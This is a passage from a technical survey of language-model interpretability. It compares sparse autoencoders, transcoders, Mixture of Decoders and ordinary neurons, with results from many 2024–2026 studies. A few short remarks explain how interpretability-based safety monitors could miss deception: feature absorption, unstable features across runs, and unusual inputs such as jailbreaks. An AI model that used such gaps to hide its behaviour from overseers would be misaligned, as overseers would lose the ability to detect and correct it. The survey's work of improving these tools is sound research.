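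So enough width removes the incentive in this simple setting. A real layer may never be wide enough, because language has so many rare contexts, and some of them will probably have to share a neuron. But two contexts that usually have the same next words can share one with almost no increase in loss, so training with cross-entropy should tend to group contexts with similar continuations, and a reader could make sense of some of those groups.

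Letting several neurons fire at once complicates this further. Five neurons firing two at a time can form ten pairs, enough to identify ten contexts, but each neuron then serves four of them. If there are only five contexts, using a separate neuron for each works just as well as using pairs. Extra width therefore removes the advantage of sharing neurons between contexts, but gives the network no reason to prefer one neuron per context.

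The Sparse Transformer learned to predict text with very wide layers and only eight active neurons in each. Its neurons were mostly readable, which would be unlikely if the incentive to mix meanings were overwhelming. This is fairly strong evidence against the view that built-in sparsity can't work at all. It doesn't refute Bricken and colleagues, who concluded that design changes won't produce *fully* monosemantic language models, because some of the neurons had mixed meanings when they fired weakly. The model was also trained on children's stories, which have far fewer contexts than ordinary text, so it is still unknown whether a practical width would be enough for a model trained on the whole web.

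### From one layer to whole models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Many features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception.

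Researchers were also improving the SAE itself. The original penalty on the sum of activations favours making every activation smaller, including those of features that should be strongly active. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced it with TopK in 2024. JumpReLU, another replacement, gives each feature its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that both designs make it easier to separate choosing which features are active from estimating how active they are.

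Transcoders also date from 2024. They were followed by the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of a model's MLP layers together. It can use one feature for a concept that the model builds up over several layers, where separate transcoders would need a feature in each. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and others at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs. They started with all the features that fire on one prompt, linked them by their effects on each other, and removed those that matter little for the model's next word. McDougall and colleagues drew similar graphs for a small Gemma model and found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features and connections than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on the output.

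Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) made such tools public on a large scale. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The widest dictionaries have about a million features. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data. Only the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders, which take much more compute to train because each layer's features have to write to all the later layers.

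The method was still widely used in 2026. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as "a valuable tool", and the critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work on refusals, watermarks and image models. But researchers' priorities have moved. McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in large circuits and in debugging strange behaviour than in inventing new kinds of SAE. They also say that finding tasks on which SAEs can compete with simpler methods is an open problem.

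### Different training runs, different features

The most basic objection is that two people who run the same method on the same model get different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if both its input and output vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Larger SAEs generally overlapped less, and TopK SAEs overlapped less than SAEs trained with the older penalty.

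Some of the unshared features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a test with a maximum of 1. The other SAE had no similar feature. Any one SAE therefore misses some readable features, and even across nine runs, about 35% of an average SAE's features were unique to it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

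Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average was about 75%. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because GPT-2 is small and the SAEs had only 16,384 features. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were often about spelling or punctuation, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

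Even the unstable features together spanned much the same subspace of the activation space in each run, although the individual vectors differed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE, which was more stable than a normal one and reconstructed activations about as well.

This reply may be enough for people who want to explain a particular answer, since they may only need a stable set of features that accounts for most of the effect. It isn't enough for someone who wants to show that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, because another run of the feature-learning method might find one. A sparse-by-design model avoids this ambiguity because it has only one set of neurons. Training from a new random start would produce different neurons, but they would belong to a different model.

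### Features that split or have gaps

The number of features an SAE has also affects which ones it learns. A broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as with base64. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a feature for words starting with "L" that splits into one for uppercase "L" and one for lowercase "l". They don't think this is necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful.

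The researchers are more worried about absorption, in which a feature that seems to represent a general concept fails to fire on some instances of it. One SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B had a feature that fired on most words starting with "S" but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead. The "short" feature's output vector had a component in the "starts with S" direction that was about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount in that direction. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on whether the model could name the first letter.

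Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the model's activation on "short" is their sum. Two features can rebuild it with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature that points along the sum can rebuild it equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The second solution has fewer active features and a smaller penalty, so training leads to it. The "starts with S" feature then stays inactive on "short", an exception that nobody would guess from its description. Chanin and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple case and then found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE didn't fix it.

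This would be dangerous in a safety monitor, because a feature for deceptive behaviour could fail to activate in some cases of deception, with no indication that anything was missing.

Gemma Scope 2 uses a partial remedy called Matryoshka training. The SAE has to rebuild each activation from only its first few features, then from a larger set that includes them, and so on. If "starts with S" is in the smallest set and "short" isn't, the general feature has to fire on "short" as well, because the SAE has no "short" feature to use when it rebuilds from that set. Google DeepMind says this fixes certain flaws in its earlier SAEs, but McDougall and colleagues still list feature splitting as an open problem and ask whether Matryoshka training resolves it.

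Absorption may occur in models with built-in activation sparsity as well as in SAEs. If a layer allows only eight active neurons, having the neuron for "short" also encode "starts with S" frees one of the eight for another feature. The "starts with S" neuron could then fail to activate on "short".

### What the features leave out

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. Bricken and colleagues measured the error by replacing the MLP activations in their one-layer model with the SAE's reconstruction. The layer kept 79% of its benefit to the model's predictions with 4,096 features, and 94.5% with 131,072 features and the same sparsity penalty. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations.

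The figures above indicate that larger dictionaries leave less out, but further improvement gets harder to obtain. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so each gain would need more additional features than the last. Larger SAEs also waste more of their capacity. In the largest SAE from Templeton and colleagues, 65% of the 34 million features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

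Another reply is to use a skip transcoder, a dictionary with an added matrix that maps the layer's input directly to its output. The matrix handles the roughly linear part of the layer, so the features only have to capture the rest. This reduced the error in Gemma Scope 2's transcoders. But some of the improvement comes from moving part of the computation into the matrix, which isn't sparse and which the features don't describe.

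### Mixture of Decoders

Like a transcoder, Mixture of Decoders learns to imitate an MLP layer in a trained model. It goes further in that it is meant to be accurate enough to replace the layer permanently, so that the readable units become part of the model people run. This makes it a compromise between learning features after training and building sparsity in.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, argue that transcoders are inaccurate because they are sparse in the wrong place. If a transcoder has 32 active features, its output has to be a combination of 32 fixed vectors, however complicated the original layer's output was. Chrysos (2026), in *Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity*, a summary for the AAAI conference by one of the researchers, calls for a shift from sparse neurons to sparse layers. In a Mixture of Decoders, the hidden neurons stay dense,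 and the layer chooses among tens of thousands of experts that each transform all of them:

$$y \approx \sum_n a_n W_n h$$

Here $h$ is the list of hidden activations, $W_n$ is expert $n$'s output matrix, and $a_n$ is expert $n$'s weight. TopK sets all but a few of these weights to zero.

Separate matrices would be far too large. For a layer of GPT-2 with 21,490 experts, they would contain about 51 billion weights. Oldfield and colleagues instead give all the experts one shared matrix $D$, and give each expert only a list of multipliers $c_n$, one for each output dimension. The sum then simplifies to

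$$y \approx \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) \odot (D h)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. This takes about 19 million weights. For example, suppose $Dh$ is (2, 1, −1) and two experts are active. The first has weight 1 and multipliers (1, 0.5, 2), and the second has weight 0.5 and multipliers (−0.5, 2, 1). Their weighted sum is (0.75, 1.5, 2.5), so the output is (1.5, 1.5, −2.5).

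If none of an expert's multipliers is zero, its matrix has the same rank as $D$, so it can produce outputs in as many independent directions as $D$ can. One active expert is therefore much more flexible than one transcoder feature, which can only add varying amounts of one vector.

The researchers trained 108 sparse layers for four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, the models predicted text better when the original layer was replaced with a Mixture of Decoders than with a transcoder or skip transcoder of about the same size. The difference was greatest when few units were active, which is also when there is the least to interpret. Individual experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting topics, such as categories of news, and at steering the model's text when strengthened one at a time.

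These tests mostly show that people can tell when an expert is active and roughly what it is about. It is harder to tell what the expert does. A transcoder feature adds the same vector every time it fires, but an expert's output depends on thousands of dense hidden activations, so two tokens that use the same expert can get very different vectors from it. Mixture of Decoders is more accurate partly because it keeps those polysemantic neurons, and explaining an expert's output still requires explaining them.

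## The case that ordinary neurons can already be read

Mixture of Decoders keeps a model's original neurons but does not interpret them. That choice reflects a belief, shared by most supporters of built-in sparsity and dictionary learning, that ordinary neurons mix too many concepts to be useful. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread, but by then other researchers had already begun to publish evidence that neurons are much easier to read than the field had assumed. If they are right, people can study a model's neurons directly, without training a second model or redesigning the first.

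### Gated neurons and their two signs

Part of the argument depends on the gated neurons in many current models, which compare the input with two patterns and multiply the results:

$$g = w_{gate} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{up} \cdot x, \qquad a = \sigma(g)\,u$$

The function $\sigma$, usually SiLU or GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so $g$ works as a gate. When $g$ is clearly negative, the neuron hardly fires, and when $g$ is positive, $u$ sets the sign of the activation.

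Take a neuron with $w_{gate} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{up} = (0, 1)$, using SiLU.

| Input | $g$ | $u$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 | −0.4 |

The neuron fires strongly on two inputs that are at right angles to each other. With the gate open, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

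The activation is strongly positive when the input points along $w_{gate} + w_{up}$, and strongly negative when it points along $w_{gate} - w_{up}$. (Shabalin and Piotrowski write the second direction as $w_{up} - w_{gate}$, which is the opposite direction along the same line.) The two cases produce opposite outputs because a negative activation reverses the value vector that the neuron adds.

In the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski surveyed, the two patterns were nearly at right angles, and strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common. Someone who ranks a neuron's activations by absolute value will therefore see a mixture of the two patterns and may conclude that the neuron is polysemantic. Counting each sign as a separate unit avoids this mixing. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire call these units poles.

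### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

Earlier researchers usually found much larger circuits when they used neurons than when they used SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difference to two choices in the search method.

Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons, but each entry is a sum over all the layer's hidden neurons. The layer applies a function to each hidden neuron separately but not to each output entry, so training has little reason to line concepts up with the output entries. Switching to hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

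The other choice was how to estimate a neuron's importance. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement, where the model should follow "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two phrases by the rate at which a small change in that activation affects the model's preference for "are". If the activation is 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference, the score is 0.4.

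The usual way to estimate that effect is to average several noisy measurements. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which takes one measurement in a simplified copy of the network. The copy fixes the attention patterns and some other nonlinear parts at their values for the given sentence. RelP also halves the credit passed back through each multiplication. Otherwise, a gated neuron with $a = gu$ would pass the full amount $gu$ to both the gate and the other input, counting it twice.

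Circuits in Llama 3.1 8B were chosen using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested on 40 more pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb. With about 200, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, the circuit alone reproduced nearly all of the model's verb preference, and removing the circuit eliminated nearly all of it. SAE circuits of the same size did no better. On a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons handled steps such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those neurons could change the answer.

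This is good evidence that a circuit can be small without built-in sparsity, at least for simple grammar. It is weaker evidence that the neurons are readable, since a neuron that helps with grammatical agreement could also respond to dates in other text.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Mengyu Ye and others tested more directly whether ordinary neurons are readable in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They applied a threshold to the neurons' activations and scored what remained as if it came from a sparse autoencoder. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, the neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

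Transcoders are designed to find better units than neurons, so it is a little odd that they do no better. Shabalin and Piotrowski's explanation is that many of the units transcoders learn are neurons. Each sign of a gated neuron has an input and an output vector, as a transcoder feature does, so the two are easy to compare. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a *neuron feature* if both of its vectors have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two random vectors in a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches aren't coincidences.

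They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives results for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders two-thirds of the way through each of four models.

| Model | Neuron features, as a share of all features | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

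The second column is much higher because neuron features fire over ten times as often as other features on average. The first column rises with model size partly because larger models have more neurons for features to match, while these transcoders all have about 262,000 features.

The share of activations that neuron features account for also depends on the layer. In Gemma 3 4B, it is almost zero in the early layers and over half from the middle onwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would make them worse targets for the transcoder.

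The features that don't match neurons look less trustworthy. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. With 32,000 features per transcoder, about 9,800 reappeared, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 you get by counting each neuron in the layer twice. So in transcoders, the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in SAEs seems to affect mostly the features that don't match neurons.

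They also compared Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input entry changes each output entry, so it describes how the layer behaves near a given input. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05.

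In TopK transcoders, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions, as if training had barely used them, but in a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved well away from where they started. Starting a transcoder's input vectors at neuron directions raised the share of features that ended up close to a neuron from 11% to 92%, with little effect on accuracy. Several different dictionaries can evidently imitate the same layer about equally well, so a high share of neuron features partly reflects the training method.

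### Replacing a layer and sorting its passages

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether the strongest neuron activations could replace the whole layer. They kept between 32 and 128 activations per token and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this at first gave a larger squared error than always predicting the average output. They corrected this by training one matrix per layer to adjust the output.

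After the correction, the model's next-word probabilities stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although transcoders copied the layer's output more accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders copy makes little difference to the model's behaviour. The comparison isn't quite even, because they trained the matrix partly on next-word probabilities and report no similar training for the transcoders.

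Shabalin and Piotrowski tested readability with a sorting task. A language model sees ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then has to say which set a final passage belongs to. When all the passages came from the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the passages came from the full range of a unit's cached activations, neurons did noticeably worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's broader activations form several clusters, each with a coherent meaning.

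They also looked for the single unit that best detected each of 113 properties of a text, such as its sentiment or whether it was toxic. The score is the chance that the unit ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons averaged 0.877 and transcoder features 0.849. Neurons scored higher in all nine pairings of a model with a transcoder.

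Tests on a few behaviours that other researchers had already explained gave similar results. One group had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in a single layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched those neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94% to 31%.

### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders do clearly better on common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 pairs, picked the unit in the first six layers that best detected each pair, and checked whether the passage that most strongly activated the unit contained the pair.

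| Units | Strongest passage contains the pair |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, plain TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

The neurons in Gemma 3 4B still detected the pairs very accurately, with an average score of 0.988. But a neuron can detect a pair accurately without representing it, for example if it fires moderately on "social security" and much more strongly on something unrelated. This also makes the results on the 113 properties less impressive, since a neuron may separate positive from negative examples of a property without representing it.

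The last row is encouraging for expert sparsity. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture of experts, has about 90,000 neurons in each layer's routed experts, compared with 10,240 per layer in Gemma 3 4B. Its neurons matched about as many pairs as the Qwen model's Matryoshka transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that larger mixtures of experts might eventually have neurons as specific as transcoder features, but they tested only one mixture of experts this way.

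Transcoders can also combine several polysemantic neurons into a feature that responds more specifically. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons in one late layer. Some transcoder features in that layer combine two to four neurons and respond more specifically to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such combinations.

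### Whether each neuron has one main job

Cammarata makes the boldest version of this case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire. The essay starts with InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the field's early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and researchers took this as evidence of superposition.

Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. The account mentions no limit on how many neurons fire. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. A single neuron that covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions split into neurons for specific kinds in the larger ones. If superposition were the explanation,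 we would expect the smaller networks to put unrelated concepts on the same neuron.

In the essay, Cammarata also reinterprets a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The compression experiment with the Sparse Transformer is a partial counterexample. When Korznikov and colleagues compressed a sparse layer to an eighth of its width, one neuron mixed body parts with time expressions rather than representing one broader concept. But their narrow layer had to copy an existing set of concepts, while Cammarata's small networks could learn their own. The two results are compatible if superposition can happen but ordinary training usually doesn't produce it.

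Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Offshoots are thought to appear as a neuron develops during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

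These figures are far higher than earlier ones. In the SoLU study, raters found about 35% of ordinary neurons interpretable, and a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started put the share at about 1.7%. Better tools and counting each sign separately probably explain some of the difference. Some must also come from how "interpretable" is defined, since a strict rater could call "iy" and "do it yourself" two concepts. Cammarata says the number depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing, and describes the audits as preliminary. It would help to know how often raters find "one main job with offshoots" in passages shuffled together from several neurons, because the 90% figure would mean much less if they often do.

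Other researchers were sceptical, according to the same news report. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90%, because a person could understand what each neuron responds to and still know very little about how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

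There is also a theoretical reason to expect readable neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is needed much more in the stream and superposition in both places would cause too much interference. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, about 348,000 neurons across 34 layers share a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions.

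### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues followed Cammarata's essay in November 2026 with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more technical study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

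That small figure is an average over all tokens. If a model's loss rose from 2.00 to 2.06 and the whole increase fell on 1 token in 100, the typical probability of the right answer on those tokens would fall by a factor of over 300. Weak activations could therefore matter a lot in rare cases while having little effect on this test.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second group for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

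Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions anything close to the neuron's concept. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a judge predicted from the description. The predicted values undid some of the damage from switching the neuron off, reaching 73% of the most that such a replacement could undo.

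The sparsity figures all come from one model, so inneratom-ai tested 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). They ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense. For each, the study measured how many neurons had to stay active on a token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
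| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The *share* of neurons needed for a complete account of what a model does on one token fell with model size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. Both sides can therefore claim support from this study.

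The largest Gemma model needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, far more than the 32 to 128 that Shabalin and Piotrowski kept in their replacement test, where the neurons only had to outperform transcoders. Studying only the top 64 neurons in each layer may show what mattered most for an answer, but it will miss a lot of what the layer did.

The reply also questions the 7.8% figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that runs on every token. If its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same limit.

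A further problem with neurons inside experts also affected Herbst and colleagues' comparison of experts with dense layers. The neurons look unusually selective on the tokens that the router sends them. When the study grouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent specialisation in those models came from sorting the tokens first. It isn't clear that this applies to Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the identity of the token.

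### What neurons write

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most tests of readability look at what makes it fire. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but both times the neuron helps the model produce the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

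They read a neuron's output with the J-lens, Anthropic's technique for finding the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to estimate how a vector at one layer affects what the model produces later. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average, so the reading is approximate.

With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, and they usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was still readable.

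*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared the directions that neurons in 12 models read from and write to. Neurons in early and middle layers tended to strengthen the direction they detected, while those in later layers tended to weaken it. A description of when a later-layer neuron fires could therefore give the wrong idea of what it does.

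A neuron's inputs can be hard to describe even when its output is clear. Predicting when the "John" neuron will fire still requires listing password crackers, Gospels and whatever else it responds to. Knowing a neuron's output is more useful for control, and a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), uses neurons to steer models and to study unlearning.

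### Unusual text

All these results depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a major reason to study models' internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary web text may do something else on a jailbreak, gibberish or a pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. The post suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts more about the model's behaviour than one could learn from reading the prompt.

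It contains no experiments, so it is a reason to run more tests, not evidence that neurons would fail them. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* includes both accuracy and stability across different texts in its definition of a basic unit. It finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both requirements, so this weakness may not be specific to neurons.

### What this would mean for built-in sparsity

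If ordinary neurons are readable when they fire strongly, limiting how many can fire would not be necessary for finding readable units. The main benefit of the limit would be that nothing is left out, because the few active neurons are the layer's whole output. A dense model also uses thousands of weaker activations that are harder to describe. Covering the whole output matters more for ruling out hidden behaviour than for explaining a typical answer.

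Expert sparsity does fairly well here, because the neurons that best matched word pairs were in a mixture-of-experts model, although a transcoder did much better. But Cammarata found dense models about as readable, so experts may add little beyond more neurons.

Even if ordinary neurons can be read, the argument for removing connections mostly still holds. A readable neuron in Gemma 3 4B still takes all 2,560 entries of the residual stream as input twice, once for the gate and once for the other input. RelP can estimate which earlier neurons mattered on a given prompt, but only a weight-sparse model guarantees that most of the other connections don't exist.

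The Sparse Transformer results are harder to reconcile with this view, because descriptions of dense neurons sorted only about 60% of passages correctly. Those models were tiny, their neurons had no gates, and the test included some weaker activations, any of which could explain the low score. To measure how much the cap still improves interpretability, researchers could train a dense and a capped model with the same gated neurons, then score descriptions of positive and negative activations separately at every level of activation.

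## Which are easier to interpret, built-in sparse neurons or learned features

Most tests of built-in sparsity compare a sparse model's neurons with those of an ordinary model. But someone studying an ordinary model can instead interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder, so built-in sparsity has to produce neurons at least as clear as those features. A few experiments compare the two directly, but such comparisons are easy to get wrong.

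### What a fair comparison needs

A sparse model could score higher than an ordinary model with an SAE for reasons that have nothing to do with sparsity. To rule these out, researchers need to keep five things equal:

- Loss. A model that predicts text badly may have learned only simple concepts, which are easy to describe. For the ordinary model, the relevant loss is the one it gets when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, since the features describe only the reconstruction.
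- Total parameters, including the SAE's own weights.
- The number of units active on each token. A unit that fires on 1 token in 1,000 usually takes less explaining than one that fires on 1 in 10.
- The layer, because early layers mostly respond to particular words and later ones often respond to something more abstract.
- The scorer, which means both the language model that judges and the way researchers choose the passages it sees.

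Some scores also depend on the total number of units. The coverage score for chess models rates each fact about the board by its best detector, so a model with more units is more likely to have a good one. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 5,000 chance of detecting a given fact well. The chance that at least one unit does is 56% with 4,096 units and 96% with 16,384, even though the average unit is no easier to interpret.

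### MoE-X on chess

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparisons. They scored the neurons in the sixth of eight layers in the ordinary chess models they trained before designing MoE-X. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached coverage of 0.53. A narrower model, with 2,048 neurons per layer and an SAE that learned 4,096 features from its residual stream, reached 0.45.

The wide model had twice as many units to choose from. Yang and colleagues say the two models have similar total parameters, but that seems to depend on how the SAE is counted. By the usual formula, the narrow model has about 25 million weights, the wide one about 75 million and a single SAE about 4 million. The totals are close only if every layer has its own SAE, which brings the narrow model to about 59 million. The SAE was also fairly small, and a larger one might have closed the gap. It had eight features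 per dimension of the residual stream, whereas Bricken and colleagues learned up to 256 features per neuron.

The winning model wasn't sparse, either. Its result is evidence for using wider layers, and perhaps for the view that ordinary neurons are readable when there are enough of them, but not for limiting how many neurons fire.

Yang and colleagues then compared nine designs with the same number of active parameters, using both coverage and the board-reconstruction score.

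| Design | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, gated (GEGLU) | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
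| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The models have nearly equal losses, which is a strength of this experiment, but they differ in total size. Switch and MoE-X have 16,384 neurons per layer and the dense models have 4,096, so some of the gain in coverage may come from having more candidate neurons. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, so it may have had more training. The number of units can't explain all the differences in score, though, because Monet and PEER also have many small experts and scored below the ordinary GELU model.

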